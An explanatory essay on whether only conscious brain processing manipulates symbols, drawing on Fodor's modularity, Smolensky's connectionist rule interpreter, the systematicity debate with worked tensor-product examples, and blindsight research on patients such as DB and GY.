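# Conscious and Unconscious Processing in the Brain: Is Only the Conscious Part Symbol Manipulation?

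## What the claim says and what would test it

Much of what the human brain does is unconscious. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but have no idea how they did it. When they add 27 and 45, however, they go through steps they can describe: seven and five make twelve, put down the two, carry the one. Some thinkers take this contrast as a sign that the unconscious part of the brain works like specialised circuitry, and that only conscious thought handles abstract symbols, much as a person doing a sum on paper handles digits.

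The history of computing gives the view some of its appeal. When Alan Turing described his abstract computing machine in 1936, he modelled it on a person working through a calculation by rote. In that paper "computer" still meant a human, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, Turing assumed that mental objects are discrete and symbolic and that only one is in awareness at a time. So the theory of symbol manipulation began as a description of deliberate, conscious work. Later theorists extended it to unconscious processes, such as the detection of contours in early vision, and much of the dispute is about whether they were right to do so.

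The view breaks into three claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others:

- **Claim 1.** Unconscious processing in the brain works like dedicated hardware.
- **Claim 2.** No unconscious process in the brain manipulates abstract symbols.
- **Claim 3.** All conscious processing is manipulation of abstract symbols.

Claims 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. If Claim 2 is true, all symbol manipulation in the brain is conscious, but consciousness may also include other things, such as pains, colours and tunes. If Claim 3 is true, consciousness consists only of symbol manipulation, but unconscious processes may manipulate symbols too. Neither claim implies that symbol manipulation is enough to produce consciousness. Claim 2 is about where symbol manipulation happens in the brain, so someone can accept it and still deny that a machine doing sums is aware of anything.

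### Symbols and graded quantities

Symbol manipulation means step-by-step operations on discrete, reusable items, under rules that apply whatever the items stand for. It has three marks.

One property of symbols is discrete identity. An item either is a given symbol or is not, so a badly written 7 is still a 7. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a reader can easily strike the word "red" out of the phrase "a red dog" but cannot so easily take the red out of a picture of a red dog.

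Another is that the rules apply to any item of the right form. A reasoner may infer B from "A or B" and "not A", whether A is about the weather or tax. Philosophers call such a procedure formal because it depends on the shape and arrangement of the symbols, not their meaning.

Another mark is recombination. The parts of "John loves Mary" also make "Mary loves John", and John is the same item in both. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, call this role-filler independence. They defend the language of thought, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thinking uses an inner system of sentence-like symbols, but treat its properties as matters of degree. A process might therefore show one or two of these marks and lack the rest.

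Graded processing is computation on continuous quantities, such as firing rates and connection strengths, with no discrete symbols. In a graded model, patterns across many units carry the meaning, and a single unit usually has none by itself. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, warn against equating the difference between symbolic and graded processing with the difference between digital and analogue. Nearly all graded models run on digital machines, and this does not make them symbolic. The distinction depends on whether the items that the rules act on are also the items that carry the meaning.

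Column addition has all three marks of symbol manipulation. To add 27 and 45, a person recalls that 7 and 5 make 12, writes 2 and carries 1. The tens are then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 72. Each digit is one of ten possibilities, the carrying rule is the same for every pair of digits, and the 5 would be treated the same way in 54 or 1,685.

Now suppose that the person has only a feeling for how big each number is. (Rounding to 30 + 45 does not count, since that is column addition with easier digits.) The feeling varies around the true value from one occasion to the next, and it varies more for larger numbers. For illustration, suppose its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 15 per cent of the number, or about 4 for 27 and 6.8 for 45. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(4.05² + 6.75²), or about 7.9. The estimates centre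 on 72, and roughly two in three fall between 64 and 80.

Estimators and column adders make different mistakes. An estimator answers 71 or 73 about as often as 72. A column adder who forgets the carry answers 62, exactly ten short, and one who writes down the whole 12 answers 612, which no estimator would give. The difference grows with larger numbers. For 627 + 145, the estimator's standard deviation rises to about 97, while a column adder who forgets the single carry is still exactly ten short. Eliasmith and Bechtel describe the same pattern under damage, where a symbolic model that loses a part tends to lose a whole concept, while a graded one loses accuracy.

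The sense that the answer is "about seventy" is itself conscious, which complicates Claim 3. Either some conscious processing is graded, in which case Claim 3 is false, or the estimating is unconscious and only its result enters awareness. A defender of Claim 3 has to argue for the second option and still explain why the result should count as a symbol.

### Dedicated hardware, modules and a calculator

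Dedicated hardware is a circuit that does one job and cannot be instructed to do another. Evolution, learning or an engineer may have given it that job.

Fodor gave the idea its best-known psychological form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He described a module as a specialised processor that handles one kind of input and is largely closed to other knowledge. This closure, or "informational encapsulation", is one of nine features he listed, and it is close to essential according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Modules also start up whether or not the person wants them to, finish within about half a second, and pass only their final output to consciousness.

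Face recognition fits much of this. The fusiform gyrus, a brain region, is a leading candidate for its circuitry, and brain damage can destroy the ability while sparing most of the rest of vision. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1994) describes LH, a student who could not recognise his own mother after a car accident. His girlfriend wore a special ribbon so that he would know her. Yet LH could pick out two photographs of the same stranger almost as well as anyone.

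Researchers disagree about how closed such systems are. Psychologists cut the first sound from a word and played "*eel is on the axle" to listeners, who heard "wheel". When the sentence ended with "orange" instead, they heard "peel". A listener's understanding of the sentence apparently affects what they hear. This counts against strict encapsulation more than against Claim 1, since a speech system that uses context may still do nothing except process speech.

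A brain full of dedicated hardware could still manipulate symbols unconsciously, since a pocket calculator is dedicated hardware that manipulates symbols. In another work, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block explains the simplest kind of adding circuit, which works in binary, where 10 stands for two. Both digits to be added go to each of two gates. The exclusive-or gate gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, and the AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1.

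| Digits in | Exclusive-or gate (right-hand digit) | AND gate (carry) | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Two of these circuits and one more gate make a unit that can also add a carry from the column to its right, and a long enough row of these units can add numbers of any length. For example, 27 is 011011 in binary and 45 is 101101. When they are added from right to left, each of the six columns produces a carry, and the answer is 1001000, which is 72.

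The circuit's gates respond to numerals, the marks that stand for numbers, and not to how large a number such as 27 is. The circuit adds numbers only because its changes from one numeral to another correspond to the sums. It has discrete digits that can stand in any column, and it applies the same rule whichever digits come in. It is also completely dedicated to adding, and no instruction will make it recognise a face. So Claim 1 could be true of every unconscious process in the brain and Claim 2 could still be false.

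The philosopher John Searle objected that this sort of description is too easy to apply, since if we can label its states however we like, we could say that a wall adds 0 and 1. Block replies that the pattern must also hold for sums the device might have done, so that a different input would have produced the matching output. The same requirement applies to brains. A single correct response is poor evidence of a rule, so an experimenter has to vary the items and see whether the answers still fit the rule.

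Fodor's module for understanding sentences is dedicated and unconscious, but it is also symbolic, because it contains a grammar and draws inferences from it. Claim 2 could still be true if Claim 1 were false, because flexible machinery can be graded. Large language models take on new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, and the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses* that their computation runs on units below the level of symbols.

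### Which kind of consciousness

Block's paper on LH is better known for its distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, which affects all three claims. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the one who has it. A content is access conscious when it is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, in Block's wording as quoted in Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise*. Whether one kind can occur without the other remains contested. Mudrik and colleagues argued in 2025 that Block had confused two conditions for consciousness with two types of it, and proposed that a conscious state must meet both. Phillips replied in 2026, in *In defense of a distinction*, that a definition cannot settle whether experience occurs without access.

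Experiments mostly measure access, because they depend on what people can report or choose. When a person denies seeing a word, this shows that they lacked access to it, but we can only infer that they had no experience of it. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block asks how anyone could tell whether representations inside one of Fodor's modules are phenomenally conscious. If some are, a symbol-using module would refute Claim 2 for access consciousness but perhaps not for phenomenal consciousness.

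"Unconscious" also has two senses. Unconscious content is a stimulus that an awake person does not experience. For example, some patients with face blindness say they do not know whose face they are seeing, yet the face speeds their response to a related name, as it does in other people. In an unconscious state, such as general anaesthesia, the person is not awake. Negative results for one sense do not carry over to the other. For example, a failure to find symbol manipulation under anaesthesia would leave open whether awake people manipulate symbols they are not aware of.

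### Evidence and the four positions

All three claims are universal, so one good counterexample would refute any of them, and no number of favourable cases could prove one outright. An unconscious process that takes on a new task by instruction would refute Claim 1. An unconscious process with the three marks of symbol manipulation would refute Claim 2, and a conscious process without them would refute Claim 3.

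Symbol manipulation has become harder to recognise from behaviour, though. Psychologists used to infer that people use symbols and rules from their ability to understand endless new combinations of familiar parts. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that artificial networks now have this ability too, so it no longer justifies the inference. They add that people fall short of the symbolic ideal, for instance when their knowledge of the world interferes with their judgement of whether an argument is valid. This matters for Claim 3, because a rule that applies whatever the items stand for should not be affected by such knowledge. A defender can call these lapses in applying a rule, but then needs independent evidence that people were using one. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing error patterns, reaction times and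 what people can put into words, as well as accuracy.

Looking inside does not settle the matter either. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks whose internal states are long lists of continuous numbers. If a network simply added its numbers for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the total would be the same for "dogs chase cats". They tested whether it instead multiplies each word's list by a list for the word's role and adds the products:

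cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object

When they replaced the networks' own states with states computed from a formula of this kind, the networks' behaviour changed little or not at all. They could also edit the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network responded as if the lawyer were the clever one. So graded activity in neurons does not prove that symbols are absent.

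Whether this is symbol manipulation is a separate question. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues deny that products of this kind preserve the identity of the original parts. Chalmers accepts that thought has sentence-like structure but denies that the computation operates on the sentence-like parts. He thinks such operations are a tiny fraction of what a network can do with its states. If symbol manipulation is defined as operations on discrete items, Chalmers has the stronger position, and a counterexample to Claim 2 needs those operations as well as a structured representation.

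These disagreements sort people into four camps. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find symbols in both conscious and unconscious processing, including deliberate reasoning, perception and automatic judgement, though they allow that the mind uses other formats too. Chalmers comes closest to finding symbols in neither, although he argues about thought in general without dividing it this way. No one fully holds that only unconscious processing is symbolic, but Fodor came near this view in 2000, when he confined classical computation to modules and doubted that it could explain open-ended reasoning. His division does not quite match the one between unconscious and conscious, since much open-ended reasoning is also unconscious. Peter Carruthers comes near the same view by a different argument, holding that thought is unconscious and only its sensory forms are conscious. Paul Smolensky, a co-author of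 the 2026 work on networks, is the most careful member of the camp that treats only conscious processing as symbolic. In 1988 he assigned conscious rule-following and intuition to two different processors.

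## Smolensky's two processors: conscious rules and unconscious intuition

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) divided the mind between two processors, mainly to explain what connectionism was for. Connectionism tries to explain thought with networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its critics often allowed that such networks might model early vision but little else, while its supporters often wrote as if rules and logic had no place in psychology. Smolensky wanted to give rules a place in conscious thought.

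### The rule interpreter and the intuitive processor

Smolensky starts from knowledge that people share, such as the laws of physics or the laws of a country. People put this knowledge into words so that many of them can use it, they can check one another's conclusions, and beginners with no feel for the subject can still apply it. In his view, someone who follows such instructions step by step is running them like a program. He calls the machine that runs them the conscious rule interpreter. It is a virtual machine, which means that it is defined by the steps it carries out, whatever hardware it runs on. A calculator app on a phone is another example. The interpreter's rules use the concepts that the person consciously uses for the task, such as "column" and "carry" in addition.

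This would explain why computer programs modelled deliberate thought so well. Turing's theory formalised the instructions that people can reliably follow, and an ordinary computer follows the same kind of instructions faster and without mistakes. So a program that imitates a novice working through a physics problem ought to succeed, but its success is little evidence of how an expert sees the answer without working through the steps.

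The intuitive processor does the rest. Smolensky thinks this probably includes all animal behaviour and a huge share of human behaviour, such as perception, practised movement, fluent speech, and the hunches of good problem solvers and game players. As people practise a task, it passes from the rule interpreter to the intuitive processor.

Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that intuition also follows rules, but unconsciously. A native speaker would apply rules of grammar without noticing, and a physics expert would apply streamlined versions of the rules that a novice recites. Smolensky calls this the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the rules are like sentences that the processor works through in order, and their symbols stand for the same things as the person's conscious concepts.

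Smolensky rejects the hypothesis but says he is not going to argue against it. He only lists why connectionists had turned away from it: programs built on it were brittle, writing common sense down as rules seemed impractical, and it had revealed almost nothing about how the brain stores knowledge. These are reasons to try another approach, but they mostly concern the artificial intelligence of the 1980s. They do not show that no unconscious process in the brain follows rules, which is what Claim 2 requires.

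He replaces it with the subsymbolic hypothesis. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit. The numbers change smoothly according to an equation, and all the processor's knowledge lies in the connection strengths in that equation. As in other graded models, patterns over many units represent concepts, and each unit stands for some finer feature. For example, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses. A speaker thinks of "go" and "went", but the network's units stood for features such as a rounded sound after a front sound and before a back one.

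The hypothesis also says that the processor can be described completely and exactly only at the level of the units. Any account in terms of concepts and rules will be approximate or incomplete, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. This claim conflicts with the symbolic view. Simulating a network on a computer does not remove the conflict, because the program's symbols stand for activity levels and connection strengths, not for coffee or verbs. Smolensky accepts that it would be a "genuine defeat" for the research programme if networks turned out to be exactly running symbolic programs.

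### Many soft constraints at once

A network of this kind has soft constraints instead of rules. A positive connection between two units means that if one is on, the other should be on too, and a negative connection means that if one is on, the other should be off. The size of the connection's weight is the strength of the constraint. No single constraint determines the result, because the others can override it.

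Smolensky and his colleagues built such a network for rooms. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features and calculated the connections from the answers. The network had no unit for "kitchen". Given a ceiling and an oven, it still settled on a room with a coffee pot and a coffee cup but no fireplace or computer.

A much smaller network, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. The connection between oven and coffee pot is +3, between oven and computer −4, and between coffee pot and computer +2, since offices tend to have both. The oven unit is on. Every other unit adds up its connections to units that are on, and switches on if the total is above zero. The coffee pot gets +3 and switches on. The computer gets −4 from the oven and +2 from the coffee pot, a total of −2, so it stays off. If the room also has a desk, with a connection of +5 to the computer, the computer's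 total becomes +3 and it switches on.

Smolensky measures how well a whole answer fits by its harmony, which here is the sum of the connection strengths between units that are both on.

| Answer | Harmony with an oven | Harmony with an oven and a desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee pot only | 3 | 3 |
| Computer only | −4 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

The network ends up at the highest number in each column without listing the alternatives. (Smolensky's own harmony networks also add some randomness, which fades as they settle.) The desk makes the network drop a conclusion it had already reached. Under the rules of logic, by contrast, B follows from "A or B" and "not A" whatever else the reasoner learns.

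A network can still look as if it follows rules. Smolensky and his colleague Riley built one that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. Some of its units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the others represents one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. According to Ohm's law, voltage is current times resistance. These three quantities can each rise, fall or stay the same, which makes 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them. If current and resistance both rise, the voltage must rise, but if one rises and the other falls, the voltage can rise, fall or stay the same. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law consists of many such units, none of which contains the law itself.

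The units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles. On a coarser scale, parts of the network settle on parts of the answer one after another, in essentially the order in which a rule-based program would derive them. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the correct answer, so the laws of physics perfectly describe its ideal behaviour. Under worse conditions, it differs from a rule-based program. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can. If there is too little information, it settles on one of the answers that fit, and if there is too little time, it makes more mistakes.

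This network handled one circuit, and its designers put the knowledge in by hand. Even so, it suggests caution in testing Claim 2. A system can give correct answers under good conditions whether or not it contains rules, so cases in which people are hurried or have conflicting information are more informative.

### Conscious rules from the same network

In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) builds the conscious rule interpreter out of the same network that handles everything else. If conscious thought used a separate symbol processor that worked on different principles, he argues, it would be hard to see how the two communicate, how a rule turns into a skill, or why people make mistakes when they apply logic.

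Following a memorised rule requires the ability to understand sentences, which fluent speakers do intuitively, and a memory that can recover a whole pattern from part of it. Suppose a person adding 27 and 45 has memorised the sentence "if a column comes to ten or more, write the last digit and carry one". When the person finds that 7 and 5 make 12, the activity that represents this situation matches the first half of the sentence, and memory restores the second half. Understanding language then lets the person turn "carry one" into the act of carrying. This creates a new situation, which brings back another rule.

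On this account, people follow rules step by step because they can carry out only one verbal instruction at a time, not because the network is serial. Smolensky speculates that pianists, who read several notes together, might follow more than one musical rule at once. The choice of rule is intuitive, since people retrieve whichever rule in memory best fits the situation, even when none fits well. So conscious rule-following is only a close approximation to a symbolic program, and every step depends on graded processing.

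The network stores the two kinds of knowledge differently. A person can learn a rule by reciting it, and the rule then applies in any context. Intuitive knowledge takes long experience to acquire, and its effects depend on everything else stored in the same connections. Smolensky uses this to explain why children who once said "went" start to say "goed". The old connections produced "went" reliably while the child knew only a few verbs, most of them irregular, but they no longer can once the child has learned many regular verbs, whose connections push towards "-ed".

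In 1987, Smolensky proposed that activity patterns that stay stable for around 100 milliseconds determine the contents of consciousness. A rule has to stay active while the person carries it out, so the person is conscious of it. Once the connections can do the task directly, no pattern lasts long enough, and the person is no longer aware of the steps. In 1988, he added that the patterns must also extend over large regions of the network, and he called these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

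The change matters for Claim 2. In the 1987 version, nobody could follow a retrieved rule without being conscious of it. In the 1988 version, a rule could stay active long enough to guide someone without reaching consciousness. Neither paper reports an experiment on the condition. The condition is also not specific to symbols, since a steady pattern for a colour or a chord would meet it as well as a rule does. Smolensky's theory therefore gives no support to Claim 3.

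It gives mixed support to Claim 1. Long experience can tune connections to one task until they resemble dedicated hardware, but the same network can also take on a new task from a verbal instruction. Smolensky also warned against treating his units as neurons. The units have no position in space, for example, and exchange continuous values, while distant brain areas communicate by discrete signals.

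Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build the rule interpreter, because no network understood enough language. Networks that follow written instructions are now common, and Griffiths and colleagues list training on instruction-following among the advances behind them. This supports Smolensky's view that a network can serve as the rule interpreter, but it does not show that modern networks work the way he proposed, by retrieving a stored rule and interpreting it.

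### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Also in 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known attack on connectionism as a theory of the mind. Their main argument starts from what they called systematicity, the fact that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points out that they meant systematicity as a claim about how the mind represents things, not only about what people can do.

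If thoughts are symbol structures, systematicity follows, since a mind that has symbols for John, Mary and loving can combine them in either order. Its rules of inference also apply to the parts of these structures, so anyone who can infer "someone loves Mary" from "John loves Mary" can also infer "John loves someone".

In a network, by contrast, nothing guarantees that the pattern for "John loves Mary" contains anything for John. Which pattern leads to which depends on the connection strengths, and these depend on the network's earlier input. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the problem with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store it would be a list, and a speaker with that list would make no mistakes. But the list does not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather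 than just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, but they wanted to know why no mind has only half of the ability.

They made similar arguments from two other features of thought, which *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) lists as productivity and inferential coherence. Productivity is the ability to form an unlimited number of new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Someone can think that the shop is shut, that a neighbour thinks so, that a friend doubts whether the neighbour thinks so, and so on. People lose track after a few rounds, but they get further with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than knowledge. Inferential coherence means that people who can draw one inference can usually draw others of the same form.

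This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, and its operations depend on how those parts fit together, then it is a symbol system in unusual hardware, and connectionism is only a theory of how the brain implements symbols. If it has no such parts, it cannot explain thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn advised connectionists to accept the first option. Smolensky assigns understanding sentences in one's own language to the intuitive processor, so if the argument is right, Claim 2 fails for one of that processor's main tasks.

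One weakness of the argument, which Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge in a footnote, is that a symbolic system need not be systematic either. A designer could add a rule that only certain symbols may come first, though this would make the system more complicated and the designer would have to justify the rule. So symbols make systematicity the default but do not guarantee it. Some critics also replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed.

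### Smolensky's replies

Smolensky first replied that the objection applies only to networks in which a single unit stands for a concept. A pattern over many units can have parts. In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn had suggested finding them by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky accepted this method and showed that it leaves features such as hot liquid, a burnt odour, brown liquid with a flat top, and brown liquid touching porcelain. These features represent coffee as it appears in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern.

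He saw this as a virtue, because the patterns have enough in common to play nearly the role that a fixed symbol would. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was that playing nearly the same role is not enough. If the patterns for John as lover and John as beloved are merely similar, something else must explain why a mind that can represent one can always represent the other.

His other reply was a mathematical construction, the tensor product, in which the parts are exactly the same wherever they occur. McCoy and colleagues' formula for "cats chase dogs" in the previous section is an example. A smaller example uses very short lists and leaves out the verb. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). Multiplying each number for a person by each number for a role puts the person in that role and gives a grid of four numbers. The sum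 of the two grids represents the sentence.

| | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lover's grid | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, 3 / 1, 1 |
| Beloved's grid | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, −2 / 3, 1 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

The two sentences have different grids, and each grid can be used to work out who loves whom. Adding the two numbers in each row and halving the result gives the lover. For "John loves Mary", that is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, or (1, 2), which is John. Subtracting the second number in each row from the first and halving the result gives the person loved, here (3, 1), which is Mary.

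The two sums differ only in the signs of the right-hand column, so a network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by changing those signs. The same change swaps the roles of any two people, without the network extracting either of them. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), Smolensky described the aim of his programme as computing symbolic functions without computing over symbols.

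This example has two of the marks of symbol manipulation. The operation applies whoever the two people are, and John is the same list of numbers in both roles. Discrete identity is missing, because the operation would work just as well on the list (2, 1.5), which is halfway between John and Mary. Smolensky and others have since developed systems that deliberately put blends of several symbols in one role.

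Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John is not really present in the grid, since every number in it mixes John with Mary, and that something that is not present cannot cause anything. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues raised much the same complaint decades later. Another problem was that nothing about networks in general requires tensor products, even though a designer can build a network that uses them. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that Smolensky fully accepted this point. He agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes a lot of ingenuity to achieve in a network.

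### The argument in 2026

McCoy and colleagues recently found this structure in several ordinary kinds of network that had learned their tasks without a designer building it in. They also tested an alternative that Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised in 1988, in which a network has separate, unanalysable labels such as "John-as-subject" and "John-as-object". They fitted their tensor-product formula to networks that handle lists of letters, but withheld certain combinations, such as C in third place. If the networks had used unanalysable labels, the formula could only have guessed at the withheld combinations, and would have been right one time in six for a list containing three of them. The formula did better than guessing for almost every network, often far better, so those networks were combining letters and positions in a regular way.

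The match with a symbolic system was close but not exact. When the researchers edited single parts of the internal states of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, the model responded as predicted about 90 per cent of the time. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the state GPT-OSS forms at the full stop. The decoder got 71 per cent right from the model's own states and 96 per cent right from versions cleaned up by the formula. The researchers conclude that the symbolic structure is real but noisy. They adopt Smolensky's 1988 position, now called limitivism, that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them.

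Goodale and Mascarenhas think the 1988 challenge remains unmet. They re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to it. Lake and Baroni trained the network on many small artificial languages, in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it on 100 randomly generated phrases, varying which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy ranged from 16 to 62 per cent depending on which colour was new. The network could learn to repeat something two to eight times, the range used in its training, but not once or nine times.

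These results are damaging for that network, though Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give people the same new tests. The network was trained for a single task, so it is poor evidence about large language models. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, report that large models rarely show the piecemeal understanding that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn, though small changes in wording can still cause them to make errors. Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even perfect behaviour would not explain why no minds have only half of the ability.

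A connectionist could answer that learning a language pushes any network towards the same regular structure. McCoy and colleagues' results give this some support, but the researchers also note that in earlier work, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may therefore develop regular representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. Modern networks also learn from text and computer code written by symbol-using people, so they may owe their structure to that data.

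Griffiths and colleagues propose explaining the mind at two levels, with symbols describing the problem it has to solve and graded networks describing how it solves it. Smolensky could then keep Claim 2, because the symbols would be part of the description of the task and not of the unconscious process. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that a description of the task does not explain why minds are systematic.

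McCoy and colleagues studied how networks represent sentences and lists. They did not work out which operations the networks perform on those representations, and Claim 2 is about operations. They say that strong conclusions about the brain would require looking for the same structure in brain recordings.

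## Seeing for action without awareness: blindsight and patient DF

Smolensky assigned perception and practised movement to an intuitive processor, but he reported no experiment on whether people are aware of what it does. Experiments have shown that some patients with brain damage act accurately on things they say they cannot see. These results are the best evidence for Claim 1, that unconscious processing in the brain works like dedicated hardware.

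### Guessing in the blind field

Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. Each side of V1 serves the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on the right leaves a person blind on the left. But the eyes also send signals elsewhere. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) lists ten destinations in the primate brain, and the pathways that bypass V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. Monkeys can learn to tell visual stimuli apart after losing V1. In the 1970s, researchers gave similar tests to human patients, and some did well while insisting they were only guessing. Weiskrantz and his colleagues called this blindsight.

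Their first patient was DB. In 1973, surgeons removed malformed blood vessels from the back of his right hemisphere, along with what they thought was most of its V1. The experimenters flashed a light in his blind field and asked him to guess where it was. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he could point to it, especially when it was large. He could also tell an X from an O. Weiskrantz later recalled in *The Psychologist* that the results surprised DB as well as the experimenters.

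The main method in this research is forced choice. In one version, the experimenters mark out two time intervals and show a stimulus in only one of them. The patient must say which, guessing if necessary. Someone who gets no information from the stimulus will be right about half the time, so a score well above 50 per cent shows that the patient got some information from it, even if they report seeing nothing.

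Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, tested DB in this way when he was in his sixties, using a small, faint patch of stripes. In his blind field he was right on 87 per cent of 30 trials. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 34,000 attempts. At the matching position in his sighted field he scored 50 per cent, and six people of about his age with normal vision averaged 57 per cent, which was no better than chance. So his blind field was more sensitive to this stimulus than his sighted field.

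However, DB reported some awareness on 80 per cent of those blind-field trials, a feeling "as if a finger is pointing through the screen", though he denied that it was like seeing. When the experimenters mixed blind-field and sighted-field trials at random, he reported no awareness at all in the blind field but still scored 84 per cent over 50 trials.

GY, the most studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of his left V1 in a road accident at age eight. He could follow the path of a moving spot with his hand anywhere in his blind field. In other experiments, he pressed one of two keys to report the direction of movement and one of two others to report whether he had any experience at all, however slight. When the spots were slow or low in contrast, he usually got the direction right while reporting no experience.

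TN lost V1 on both sides in two strokes 36 days apart and became blind across his whole visual field. De Gelder and her colleagues filmed him walking down a long corridor in which they had placed barriers (*Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, 2008). He went around them all, and Scientific American's *Blind man "sees," cruising through obstacle course without a hitch* reported that he never stumbled or bumped into anything. The demonstration is vivid, but unlike a forced-choice test, it has no chance level to compare his performance with.

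Only a minority of people with V1 damage show blindsight, partly because strokes and injuries rarely damage V1 alone. Differences in wiring may also matter. *Subcortical pathways to extrastriate visual cortex underlie residual vision* describes a connection that runs directly from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to a cortical area that processes motion. Among patients with damage on one side, this connection looked normal only in those who had blindsight.

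### Is blindsight faint conscious vision?

Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients do see consciously, but their vision is poor and abnormal, and they are too cautious to call it seeing. His argument rests on signal detection theory, which separates how much information a person has from how much they need before saying they saw something.

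The same faint signal can lead a blindsight patient both to deny seeing a flash and to guess well about it. Suppose that a patient's internal signal fluctuates even when nothing is there, and that a flash raises it by 1.5 standard deviations on average. An unbiased observer would say yes whenever the signal passed the halfway point, 0.75. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, who tested the patient GY, found that his threshold was about two standard deviations stricter. With a threshold of 2.75, the hypothetical patient would report only about 11 per cent of the flashes. A forced choice between two intervals involves no threshold, because the patient can pick the interval with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the patient would pick correctly about 86 per cent of the time.

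Phillips predicts that patients will report awareness if the question is less demanding, and sometimes they do. When experimenters told GY to press a key if he saw something, he responded to stimuli almost nowhere in his blind field. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same stimuli across large parts of that field. In another experiment, he knew in advance where a black disc might appear, and said he was "seeing a lot".

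Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some stimuli but doubt that this awareness explains the patients' performance. A patient cannot tell from a vague sense that something happened whether it moved left or right. Michel and Lau cite patient SL, whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi tested on several visual features in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016). SL performed at chance in four of five tasks and still reported awareness more than half of the time.

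Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker stimuli in his good field, so that he was equally accurate in both fields. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the good field and 3 per cent in the blind one. Phillips can say that GY used a stricter threshold for experiences that seemed less like vision. But GY could also bet money on his answers, and he bet high just as often in the blind field, so he was not generally more cautious there. He knew that he was doing well overall in that field, but he was worse at betting high when he was right and low when he was wrong.

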